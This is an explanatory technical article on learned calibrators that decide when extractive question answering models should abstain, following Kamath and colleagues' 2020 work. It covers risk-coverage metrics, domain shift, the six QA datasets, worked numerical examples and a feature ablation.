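# Learned calibrators for deciding when question answering models should abstain

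## Abstaining from questions the model would get wrong

In selective question answering, a system can withhold an answer that is probably wrong. A question answering model, called the base model, answers every question, and a confidence score determines whether the user sees the answer. The score can come from the base model itself or from a learned calibrator, a second and usually much smaller model trained to predict whether the base model's answer is correct.

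Abstaining is most useful when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering* (Kamath, 2020) gives the example of a model that reads a medical report and outputs whether the patient has a disease. When its confidence is low, it should pass the case to the doctor without a suggestion, since a wrong one could bias the doctor's diagnosis. Wrong answers do less harm in search engines and personal assistants, but users often ask these systems questions unlike anything in the training data, and models make more errors on such questions. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) presents a calibrator for this situation. At 80% accuracy, a system using the calibrator could answer 56% of a mixed set of questions, compared with 48% when it relied on the base model's own probabilities.

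### How a model picks an answer span

Their experiments use extractive question answering, in which the model receives a question and a passage and must return a span, a run of consecutive words from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known dataset in this format, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the one-word span "gravity". The dataset offers no list of choices, so every span in the passage is a candidate. A passage of 137 tokens (words or pieces of words), the average length in SQuAD, contains 9,453 spans.

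The base model of the 2020 experiments is a version of BERT, a pre-trained language model that Devlin and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT turns each passage token $i$ into a vector $T_i$, a list of numbers that depends on the question and on the rest of the passage. Training on question answering adds two more vectors, $S$ for the start of the answer and $E$ for its end. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is a raw score for the answer starting at token $i$, and the softmax function converts these raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

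$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The same formula with $E$ in place of $S$ gives the probability that the answer ends at a given token. The model returns the span from token $i$ to token $j$, where $j \geq i$, with the highest sum $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$. This span also has the highest product $P_{\text{start}}(i) \times P_{\text{end}}(j)$, because the denominators are the same for every span, and the product can serve as the span's probability. If a model gave "gravity" a probability of 0.9 as the first word of the answer and 0.8 as the last, the one-word span would have a probability of 0.72.

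According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end positions. Every question in SQuAD has a correct span, and some span always scores highest, so a model trained this way answers every question, even when its best span scores barely higher than the runner-up.

### Answering above a threshold

In selective prediction, a system takes an input $x$, here a passage and a question, and produces an answer $\hat{y}$ and a numerical confidence $c$ in that answer. It shows $\hat{y}$ if $c \geq \gamma$ and abstains otherwise. Whoever runs the system sets the threshold $\gamma$. Raising it usually reduces errors, but the system then answers fewer questions or, at best, the same number.

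The simplest confidence score is MaxProb, the probability that the base model gives to its top answer. With MaxProb, a system would show the answer "gravity" at a threshold of 0.7 and withhold it at 0.8. All the methods that Kamath and colleagues compare use the base model's most probable span as $\hat{y}$ and differ only in how they compute $c$. A better confidence score can therefore help the system choose which of the base model's answers to show, but it can't correct a wrong answer.

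Abstention is much older than neural question answering. Kamath traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 gave a character recognition system a "rejection channel" for ambiguous inputs, assuming that the underlying probability distributions were fully known. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener framed selective prediction as a trade-off between risk, the error rate on the inputs a system answers, and coverage, the share of inputs it answers. Early language programs could abstain without these statistical methods. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1972) flagged sentences it could not parse, and Wendy Lehnert's QUALM (1977) gave no answer when it found no chain of reasoning to support one. A network that scores spans does not fail in a comparable way, so it needs a confidence score to decide when to abstain.

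### What a calibrator is

A calibrator is a binary classifier that predicts whether the base model answered a question correctly. To build one, researchers run the trained base model on questions it was not trained on and whose answers are known. They label each of the model's answers right or wrong, compute features of each question, and fit the classifier to predict the label from the features. For a new question, the confidence $c$ is the classifier's probability that the base model's answer is right.

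The classifier can be very simple. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gave it seven numbers per question: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. Computing these features requires no access to the base model's internals, and fitting the forest takes far less computation than retraining the base model.

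The calibrator has to be trained on questions from outside the base model's training set. A model usually does better on questions it was trained on than on new ones, so a calibrator fitted to its answers to training questions would learn from unrealistically accurate answers. Kamath and colleagues therefore took the calibrator's SQuAD questions from the dataset's validation portion, which the base model had not been trained on.

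The labels are also specific to one base model. If a stronger model correctly answers a question that BERT gets wrong, that question has opposite labels for the two models. The labels depend on the marking rule too, which in these experiments is exact match. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes the SQuAD version of the rule, which counts an answer as correct only if its text equals a reference answer once articles and punctuation are removed. Under that rule, "under gravity" is an error if the only reference is "gravity", though few readers would object to it. A calibrator learns to predict whether the rule will mark an answer correct, even where readers would disagree with the rule.

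Dong, Quirk and Lapata used a calibrator in 2018 for semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into formal representations. In 2019, Rodriguez and colleagues took a similar approach to deciding when a program should answer a quiz question. Both groups trained and tested on data from the same distribution. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues added a test set that differs from the base model's training data.

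### Ranking, calibration and unanswerable questions

Selective prediction only needs confidences that rank right answers above wrong ones. The name "calibrator" is therefore a little misleading, because the confidences don't strictly have to match how often the system is right. For example, if a system gives four answers with confidences of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, and only the first two are right, a threshold of 0.33 separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The separation is perfect even though the confidences are poorly calibrated, with the system always right at a confidence of 0.40.

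A model is calibrated in the statistical sense if its probabilities match observed frequencies. In Kamath's example, if a weather forecaster gives a 0.3 probability of rain on each of ten days, it should rain on about three of them. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence will rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports a confidence of 0.7 on every question is perfectly calibrated on average, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

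When a test set mixes different kinds of questions, poor calibration can also hurt the ranking of answers. If a score of 0.6 goes with high accuracy on familiar questions and low accuracy on unfamiliar ones, wrong answers to unfamiliar questions will rank beside right answers to familiar ones. Standard calibration methods don't fix this. Platt scaling, for instance, passes every score through the same fitted S-shaped curve, which changes the scores but not their order. A separate curve for each kind of question could change the order, but the questions aren't labeled by kind at test time.

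Recognising unanswerable questions is a different goal, because even a capable reader could not find the answer in the passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 such questions to SQuAD to create SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers were asked to write questions that a paragraph could not answer but that had a plausible wrong answer in it. For example, one paragraph on conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, with the Act as the plausible wrong answer. Roughly half of the wrong answers that systems and people gave to unanswerable questions were the ones the crowdworkers had intended as plausible.

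Kamath and colleagues tested whether a calibrator built for selective prediction could also identify unanswerable questions. They treated a question as unanswerable when the confidence fell below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the best exact match score on SQuAD 2.0, where abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct. On 4,000 questions from the development set, the calibrator scored 54.0, MaxProb 53.1, and the majority baseline, which gives the same response to every question, 48.9. Unanswerable questions make up 50.1% of the full development set, so the calibrator's true margin over the baseline may be nearer four points than five. A larger BERT model that Devlin and colleagues trained on SQuAD 2.0 itself scored 78.7 on the full development set. That model had seen tens of thousands of unanswerable questions in training, so the comparison is weak evidence about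 calibrators, but it shows that much higher scores were possible.

Training on unanswerable questions barely helped with selective prediction either. When Kamath and colleagues trained the base model on SQuAD 2.0 instead of the original SQuAD, the calibrator's area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) went from 18.47 to 18.38. They conclude that identifying unanswerable questions and selective prediction are very different tasks. Unanswerable questions look much like answerable ones, but a base model trained on the original SQuAD gets all of them wrong, while it gets a fair share of the unfamiliar-looking questions from other datasets right.

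That explanation is reasonable, but if the base model gets every unanswerable question wrong, these are errors a calibrator is meant to catch, and this one mostly missed them. Its training data contained no unanswerable questions, and lengths and softmax probabilities may reveal little about whether a question can be answered. The result is an early sign that a calibrator can be useful for one kind of error while detecting almost none of another.

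### The six datasets

Most of these experiments use six datasets, which Fisch and colleagues converted to a single extractive format for a 2019 competition on generalisation. The lengths below are averages for each dataset, in tokens.

| Dataset | Questions | Passages | Question length | Passage length | Question written from the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia paragraphs | 11 | 137 | Yes |
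| NewsQA | Crowdworkers who saw only a headline and summary | CNN articles | 8 | 599 | No |
| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league websites | Web text found through Bing | 16 | 784 | No |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Snippets from a Google search | 17 | 749 | No |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Two linked Wikipedia paragraphs | 22 | 232 | Yes |
| Natural Questions | Real Google searches | Parts of Wikipedia pages | 9 | 153 | No |

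HotpotQA questions require multi-hop reasoning, or combining facts from two paragraphs, and Kamath and colleagues kept only those that the dataset's creators had rated as hard. SearchQA "questions" are statements, like *Jeopardy!* clues, and they note that many appear word for word in the retrieved snippets. The passages in Natural Questions include lists and tables. TriviaQA's passages came from a search engine and are only loosely linked to the questions, so a passage can contain the answer string without enough evidence to support it. The experiments nonetheless treat every question in all six datasets as answerable.

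### Source, known and unknown domains

A domain is the distribution that a question comes from, which in this work means, in practice, one dataset. The source domain supplies the base model's training data and is SQuAD here. Accuracy falls sharply outside it. The SQuAD-trained model of Kamath and colleagues answered 81% of SQuAD test questions correctly, but only 48% on TriviaQA, 18% on SearchQA, and between 40% and 45% on the other three datasets. Training on more datasets narrows such gaps but doesn't close them. In the 2019 competition, entrants could train on all six datasets, and the best system still averaged only 72.5 on twelve others, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

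Known out-of-domain data is a small labelled sample from outside the source domain. It represents the unfamiliar questions that a developer can foresee. Kamath and colleagues used 2,000 such questions. Unknown out-of-domain data comes from another domain and appears only at test time. In their example, a developer might train the base model on SQuAD, fit the calibrator on a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA, and then encounter users who phrase questions like *Jeopardy!* clues. This setting is harder than ordinary domain adaptation, where the developer has at least some unlabelled examples from the test domain.

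The test set mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions:

$$p_{\text{test}} = \alpha \, p_{\text{source}} + (1 - \alpha) \, q_{\text{unknown}}$$

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is one half, with 4,000 questions from SQuAD and 4,000 from the unknown domain. Each of the five other datasets serves as the known domain, paired with each of the remaining four as the unknown domain. The main results are averages over all 20 pairings.

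Treating a dataset as a domain is convenient, but it combines many changes. Moving from SQuAD to SearchQA changes the source and length of the passages, the wording of the questions, and how questions and passages were paired. SearchQA passages are more than five times as long as SQuAD passages, so passage length, which is one of the calibrator's seven features, largely distinguishes the two datasets by itself.

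## Measuring abstention with risk and coverage

Coverage and risk both depend on the threshold. For $n$ test questions, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. At a threshold $\gamma$,

$$\text{coverage}(\gamma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \geq \gamma], \qquad \text{risk}(\gamma) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \geq \gamma]\, e_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \geq \gamma]}$$

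where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of the answers shown is one minus the risk. A system that answers nothing has a coverage of zero and no defined risk.

### A curve from ten answers

Lowering the threshold adds answers one at a time, from most to least confident, so a ranked list is enough to draw the whole risk-coverage curve. Suppose a base model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and a confidence score ranks the answers as follows.

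| Rank | Answer | Coverage | Wrong answers so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

The risk jumps at the third answer, which is wrong despite the system's high confidence, and then falls as the system adds correct answers. Coverage at 80% accuracy is the largest coverage at which the risk is 20% or less. Here it is 60%, even though the system misses the target at 30% and 40% coverage. At 90% accuracy, the system could answer only the first two questions.

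The area under the curve summarises all the thresholds. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) computes it as the mean of the risks at the $n$ coverage levels, which is 0.222 for these ten answers. A lower area is better. A random ranking would have an expected risk of 40% at every coverage, and so an expected area of 0.40. Many papers multiply the area by 100, as the 2020 experiments do.

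### The best possible ranking

Even a perfect ranker, which puts every right answer above every wrong one, has some risk at high coverage, because it can't change the base model's answers. Suppose the base model is right on a fraction $a$ of the questions. Up to a coverage of $a$, the perfect ranker shows only right answers. At a higher coverage $c$, it shows all the right answers and a further fraction $c - a$ that are wrong, so its risk is

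$$\frac{c-a}{c} = 1 - \frac{a}{c}$$

Its accuracy at that point is $a/c$. Setting this to 0.8 gives a coverage of $a/0.8$, or full coverage if $a$ is already 0.8 or more. The area is the integral of the risk from $a$ to 1, since the risk is zero below $a$:

$$\int_a^1 \left(1 - \frac{a}{c}\right) dc = (1 - a) + a \ln a$$

Geifman and colleagues derived the same formula in terms of the error rate. On 10,000 test images, the formula gave 0.04800 and the exact sum was 0.04802. The formula is less accurate for very small test sets. A perfect ranking of the ten answers above has an area of 0.113, but the formula gives 0.094.

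The formulas need only the base model's accuracy, so they can be used to check the 2020 results. Kamath and colleagues' SQuAD-trained model scored 80.95 exact match on SQuAD. Its accuracy on a half-and-half mixture of SQuAD and the unknown domain is the average of its scores on the two.

| Unknown domain | Exact match there | Accuracy on the mixture | Best coverage at 80% accuracy | Best area (× 100) |
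|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.43 | 64.69 | 80.9% | 7.13 |
| HotpotQA | 44.88 | 62.92 | 78.6% | 7.93 |
| Natural Questions | 42.78 | 61.87 | 77.3% | 8.43 |
| NewsQA | 40.45 | 60.70 | 75.9% | 9.00 |
| SearchQA | 17.98 | 49.47 | 61.8% | 15.72 |
| Average | | 59.93 | 74.9% | 9.64 |

The averages match the best possible values in the paper, 74.92% and 9.64. The same calculation at 90% accuracy gives 66.59%, which also matches the paper.

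At 80% accuracy, the calibrator increased coverage from MaxProb's 48.2% to 56.1%, closing about 29% of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ranker. It reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 20.54 to 18.47, closing about 19% of the gap on that measure.

Kamath and colleagues doubt that any method could reach the limit. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain why in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, where they bound the gap between a real system and a perfect ranker by a sum of five terms: unpredictability in the labels, the limits of the base model, errors in the ranking, chance variation in a finite sample, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. A better calibrator mainly reduces the ranking term, and it can't reduce some of the others. For example, if chance largely determines whether an annotator wrote "gravity" or "force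 of gravity" as the reference, no confidence score can predict how exact match will mark the answer. Because the sum is an upper bound, it doesn't show how much of an observed gap comes from each term.

### Setting the threshold in advance

Coverage at 80% accuracy is optimistic, because the evaluator finds the threshold by looking at which test answers are right. The developer of a deployed system has to choose a threshold before users ask anything, using a separate labelled sample, and the accuracy measured on that sample may not hold for users' questions.

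Chance alone can make the accuracy measured at a threshold differ from the true accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot's term for sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many labelled questions. Kamath and colleagues set aside 800 questions to tune the calibrator's settings. If a developer also used these to choose a threshold, and the system answered half of them with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of two percentage points. The developer would also tend to pick a threshold at which the system happened to do well on the sample.

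A larger sample doesn't help if the questions change. Rabanser and Papernot's guarantee, like most of its kind, assumes that the test questions are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In the 2020 experiments, answers with a MaxProb of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% on other datasets. A developer who relied on the SQuAD results to accept answers at that score would greatly overestimate their accuracy on unfamiliar questions. The system's overall accuracy would then depend on the share of users' questions that were unfamiliar, which the developer doesn't know either.

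Rabanser and Papernot treat this kind of shift as a separate source of loss, and recommend domain adaptation or importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the test data. Both usually require at least unlabelled questions from the new domain, and here the developer has none. Known out-of-domain data can replace them only to the extent that the two domains affect the scores in similar ways. Kamath and colleagues' main results don't include the accuracy of a system whose threshold was fixed beforehand, so the 56% coverage is what the calibrator's ranking would allow with a well-chosen threshold. A deployed system might answer fewer questions, or answer more and miss the accuracy target.

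Another way to score a system is to fix the terms of the decision before the test. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a utility with a required accuracy $t$. If a system gives $C$ right answers and $E$ wrong ones on $N$ questions, its utility is

$$U_t = \frac{(1-t)\,C - t\,E}{N} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - t)$$

A system that always abstains scores zero, and a system scores above zero only if the fraction of its answers that are correct exceeds $t$. An evaluator can therefore use this score to penalise a system for a badly placed threshold, which a risk-coverage curve does not measure.

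Maximizing utility can also lead to a different choice from maximizing coverage at a fixed accuracy. With $t = 0.8$, each right answer scores 0.2 and each wrong one scores −0.8. In the ten-answer list, showing the top six answers meets the 80% target and has a utility of 0.02 per question, but showing only the top two has a utility of 0.04. The four extra answers lower utility because only 75% of them are right, so the one error outweighs the three right answers. They still count toward coverage at 80% accuracy because the top two answers, both right, keep the overall accuracy above the target.

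### Comparing different base models

A more accurate base model raises the best possible coverage and lowers the best possible area, so a system can improve on both measures without ranking its answers any better. For example, when Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 known out-of-domain questions to the base model's training data, MaxProb's area fell from 20.54 to 19.61. The best possible area fell nearly as much, from 9.64 to 8.83, so most of the gain probably came from extra right answers. Coverage at 80% accuracy suggests a more even split, since it rose by 3.5 points while the best possible coverage rose by 1.9.

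Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting the best possible area from the observed one, and called the difference the excess area. This removes only part of the dependence on accuracy. A random ranking is equally useless whatever the base model's accuracy $a$, but its excess area is $-a \ln a$, which is 0.31 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time.

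The normalised area is the excess divided by its value for a random ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which studies language models that call software functions, reports this measure because the plain area depends on the base error rate. It also reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of measure affected the findings. One of two likelihood-based confidence scores had the better normalised area on seven of ten test splits, with two ties, but the small differences in AUROC favoured neither score consistently. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026),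 Gu and Hopkins had also tried to separate confidence from accuracy in 2023, using a measure called refinement.

Some language models learn to decline questions themselves. Such a model has no confidence score to threshold, so it yields a single point instead of a risk-coverage curve, and there is no area under the curve to report. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a model with a confidence-based system by adjusting the system's threshold until both have the same coverage, then comparing their risks. This comparison is fair at that coverage, but it doesn't show which would be better at lower or higher coverage.

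### Crossing curves and confident errors

The curves of two systems can cross, with one system having lower risk at low coverage and the other at high coverage. The better system then depends on the accuracy the operator needs. Here are two more rankings of ten answers, again with six right and four wrong.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the four errors | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 3, 5, 9, 10 |
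| Coverage at 80% accuracy | 70% | 20% |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy | 0% | 20% |
| Risk-coverage area | 0.358 | 0.259 |
| Pairs with the wrong answer above the right one | 6 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

Ranking B has a much smaller area, but an operator who needs 80% accuracy could answer more than three times as many questions with ranking A.

Real systems can differ in this way too. Kamath and colleagues tested a calibrator that did not use the softmax probabilities, and a confidence score based on how much the answer's probability varied when they randomly switched off parts of the base model. The calibrator had the lower area, 26.41 against 28.13, and the two methods had almost the same coverage at 80% accuracy, 24.57% and 24.50%. But at 90% accuracy the calibrator could answer only 0.08% of questions, compared with 15.40% for the other method.

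The area for ranking A is high because of the single error at the top. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite the area as a weighted sum of errors. In their formula, an error at rank $k$ from the top adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

because it raises the risk at its own coverage level and at every level after it. Among ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 and an error in last place 0.010. In a test set of 8,000 questions, the size that Kamath and colleagues used, moving ten errors from the bottom to the very top would raise the area by about 0.95 on the scale of 0 to 100. That is more than the 0.80 between their calibrator trained on SQuAD alone and the one trained on mixed data. Those figures are averages over many test sets, so ten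 odd questions could not explain the difference, but a comparison on a single test set could easily turn on so few.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) regard this weighting as a defect. They argue that a summary measure should improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same, and they show that the risk-coverage area can get worse instead. For example, ranking A has fewer pairs in the wrong order than ranking B but a worse area.

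Their replacement is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. Generalised risk is the number of wrong answers shown divided by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. A single early error then counts as one error in $n$, where ordinary risk would make it 100% of the answers so far. For a base model with accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

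This equals half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or the wrong one outranks the right one. By this formula, ranking A scores 0.14 and ranking B scores 0.15, so the order reverses. The second term depends only on accuracy, so AUGRC still can't be used to compare ranking quality across base models. Subtracting that term leaves a quantity that still depends on accuracy, but in a simple and known way.

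Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. The top three changed on five of the datasets when they ranked the scores by AUGRC instead of the area under the risk-coverage curve. In one comparison, a method with higher accuracy and better ranking had the worse risk-coverage area because it made a few very confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

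That last finding is the best reason to distrust AURC in question answering, where exact match also marks some correct answers as wrong. The case against AURC is weaker when labels are reliable. A doctor who will accept only the most confident answers has good reason to prefer ranking B, and AURC's heavy penalty on confident errors reflects that preference. AUGRC spreads its weight more evenly over the ranking, which suits a comparison of methods with no particular use in mind. Neither metric can replace the risk-coverage curve when the required accuracy is known.

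### One abbreviation for several measures

Papers on calibrators use "AUC" (area under the curve) for different curves. Kamath and colleagues (2020) measure the area under the risk-coverage curve, so lower is better. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) follow the same convention in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) instead measure the area under a curve of coverage against average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Higher is better on this measure, but it cannot reach 100 because the base model's own F1 limits the curve at full coverage. They report an AUC of 76.6 on TriviaQA for a calibrator that uses Kamath and colleagues' features, a value that would be far worse than random on Kamath and colleagues' scale.

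*Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) describes its "AUROC" as the area under a plot of risk against coverage, but cites a paper on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A lower area is better for the risk-coverage curve, while a higher area is better for the ROC curve. In one of the paper's experiments, the reported AUROC rises from 58.0 for MaxProb to 70.3 for the best calibrator, and coverage at 80% accuracy rises from 38.4% to 44.3%. Since the two measures improve together, the reported values are probably ordinary AUROC.

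Newer names have added to the confusion. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports AUGRC next to "AURAC", which averages accuracy over coverage, so higher values are better. Rabanser and Papernot incorrectly expand AUGRC as "Area Under the Goals-Reweighted Curve".

Papers calculate even the plain risk-coverage area in different ways. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) takes the mean of the risks, as Geifman and colleagues did. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, which would give 0.202 instead of 0.222 for the first ten-answer list. It also reports risk at 80% coverage, which is easy to mistake for coverage at 80% accuracy. For that list, risk at 80% coverage is 25%, and coverage at 80% accuracy is 60%.

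## Model scores and lengths as predictors of a correct answer

Older question answering systems often had a separate component for answer validation, which judged whether a proposed answer was correct. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, learned this judgement from data. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012) describes the last stage of Watson's software, which used machine learning to rank candidate answers by their evidence scores and estimate how likely each was to be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*, the estimate came from several rounds of logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a number between 0 and 1.

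Later systems applied the same idea to neural networks. In *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018) studied a network that translates English sentences, such as "email me if the window opens", into short programs. They computed uncertainty measures for each translation and trained boosted decision trees on held-out examples to predict its F1 score. On one dataset, the rank correlation between confidence and F1 was 0.625 for the trees and 0.477 for the network's own probability. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.793 and 0.694, respectively.

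Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, built a system to play a quiz game in which contestants can interrupt a question as it is read aloud. One model guesses the answer after every word, and a second model, the buzzer, predicts from the guesser's scores whether the current guess is right. With a fixed threshold on the guesser's top probability, the system buzzed far too early and had an estimated 1.3% chance of beating an average human player to a correct answer, compared with 30.2% with the best learned buzzer. The learned buzzers also used the way the scores changed from word to word, so not all of this gain comes from correcting the probabilities.

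### Building the 2020 calibrator

Kamath and colleagues start with 4,000 questions that the base model was not trained on, half from SQuAD and half from a known out-of-domain dataset. The out-of-domain questions come from that dataset's training portion, which the base model has not seen because it was trained only on SQuAD.

Kamath found that the base model correctly answered 60% of the questions in HotpotQA's training portion but only 45% in its validation portion, which supplies the test questions and contains only questions rated as hard. A calibrator trained on questions of all difficulty levels would have learned from answers that were correct more often than those in the test set, so the experiments keep only the hard questions.

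After labelling the base model's answers to the 4,000 questions, Kamath and colleagues turn each question into a vector of the seven features,

$$\phi(x) = (\ell_{\text{passage}},\ \ell_{\text{answer}},\ p_1,\ p_2,\ p_3,\ p_4,\ p_5)$$

where $\ell$ stands for a length and $p_1 \geq \dots \geq p_5$ are the five softmax probabilities. They fit a random forest to 3,200 of the labelled vectors and use the other 800 to choose its settings. They repeat this for ten random splits of the data and average the results.

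Each tree in the forest sorts the training examples into small groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the passage is longer than 400 tokens. A new question ends up in one leaf of each tree, and the tree's estimate is the share of right answers among the training examples in that leaf. The forest's confidence is the average of these estimates.

In an invented example with two answers and a forest of only three trees, the base model gives each answer a probability of 0.72.

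| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage length | 140 | 750 |
| Answer length | 1 | 4 |
| Five highest probabilities | 0.72, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.72, 0.21, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Estimates from the three trees | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.45 |
| Calibrator's confidence | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Suppose the first tree splits on whether the top probability exceeds 0.6 and then on whether the passage exceeds 400 tokens. Answer A falls in a leaf with 40 training questions, of which the base model got 36 right, so the tree's estimate is 0.90. Answer B falls in a leaf where the base model got 27 of 50 right, so the estimate is 0.54. The calibrator would show answer A and withhold answer B at a threshold of 0.7, whereas MaxProb would show both.

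A random forest can treat the same probability differently in short and long passages, which plain logistic regression can't do because it gives each feature one fixed weight. But when Kamath and colleagues replaced the forest with logistic regression or a small neural network, the results were only slightly worse, so the choice of classifier seems to matter less than the choice of features.

### What the features measure

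The top probability is MaxProb. The next four show how the base model distributes the remaining probability. For example, MaxProb is 0.50 whether the runner-up has a probability of 0.45, which is nearly a tie, or only 0.05, which leaves the top answer without a close rival. Kamath notes that several probabilities together capture the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how widely it is spread.

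In extractive question answering, a close runner-up can also be a slightly different version of the same answer, such as "under gravity" beside "gravity". The model may then have found the right place in the passage but given similar scores to different starting points for the answer. The closeness of the scores still helps a calibrator predict exact match.

Passage length matters partly because a longer passage contains more candidate answers. A passage of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ spans. A TriviaQA passage of average length (784 tokens) therefore has 307,720 spans, about 33 times as many as an average SQuAD passage. Passage length also helps to show which dataset a question came from.

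Kamath and colleagues don't explain why they included answer length. One plausible reason is that a long predicted span has more ways to differ from the reference by a word or two.

### Removing one feature at a time

To find out which features matter, Kamath and colleagues removed them in turn and retrained the calibrator on the rest. The table gives the results, averaged over all pairs of known and unknown domains.

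| Features | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Change | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 56.06% | | 29.42% |
| Without answer length | 55.67% | −0.39 | 29.30% |
| Without the top probability | 55.46% | −0.60 | 29.27% |
| Without the second to fifth probabilities | 54.29% | −1.77 | 26.67% |
| Without passage length | 51.73% | −4.33 | 24.24% |
| Without any probabilities | 24.57% | −31.49 | 0.08% |

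Passage length is the most important single feature. The full calibrator's coverage is 7.83 points above MaxProb's 48.23%, and removing passage length eliminates more than half of that gain. Removing answer length or the top probability makes a much smaller difference, which could be partly noise because the ablation has no confidence intervals.

It may seem odd that the top probability matters so little, when MaxProb uses nothing else and still reaches 48% coverage. The reason is that the other four probabilities largely determine it. All the probabilities sum to one, and the top one can't be lower than the second, so

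$$p_2 \leq p_1 \leq 1 - (p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5)$$

For answer A in the invented example, this puts $p_1$ between 0.10 and 0.80. In practice the range is narrower. If $p_1$ were only 0.30, half of the total probability would have to be spread over at least 25 spans outside the top five, with at most 0.02 on each. Neural networks often concentrate their probability on a few answers instead, as Rodriguez and colleagues observed with their guesser. A calibrator that isn't given $p_1$ can therefore usually infer whether it was high or low.

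Dong and colleagues found similar overlap among their measures. The probability of the network's translation correlated with the variance of its ten best candidates' probabilities, at 0.88 on the first dataset and 0.89 on the second. When they removed a group of measures that included the translation's probability, the rank correlation with F1 on the first dataset fell only from 0.625 to 0.595, so the remaining measures still contained much of the same information.

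This kind of ablation measures what a feature adds to the others, which can be far less than it would contribute alone. Removing $p_1$ lowers performance by 0.60 points and removing the other four probabilities lowers it by 1.77, but removing all five lowers it by 31.49 because the remaining features cannot replace them.

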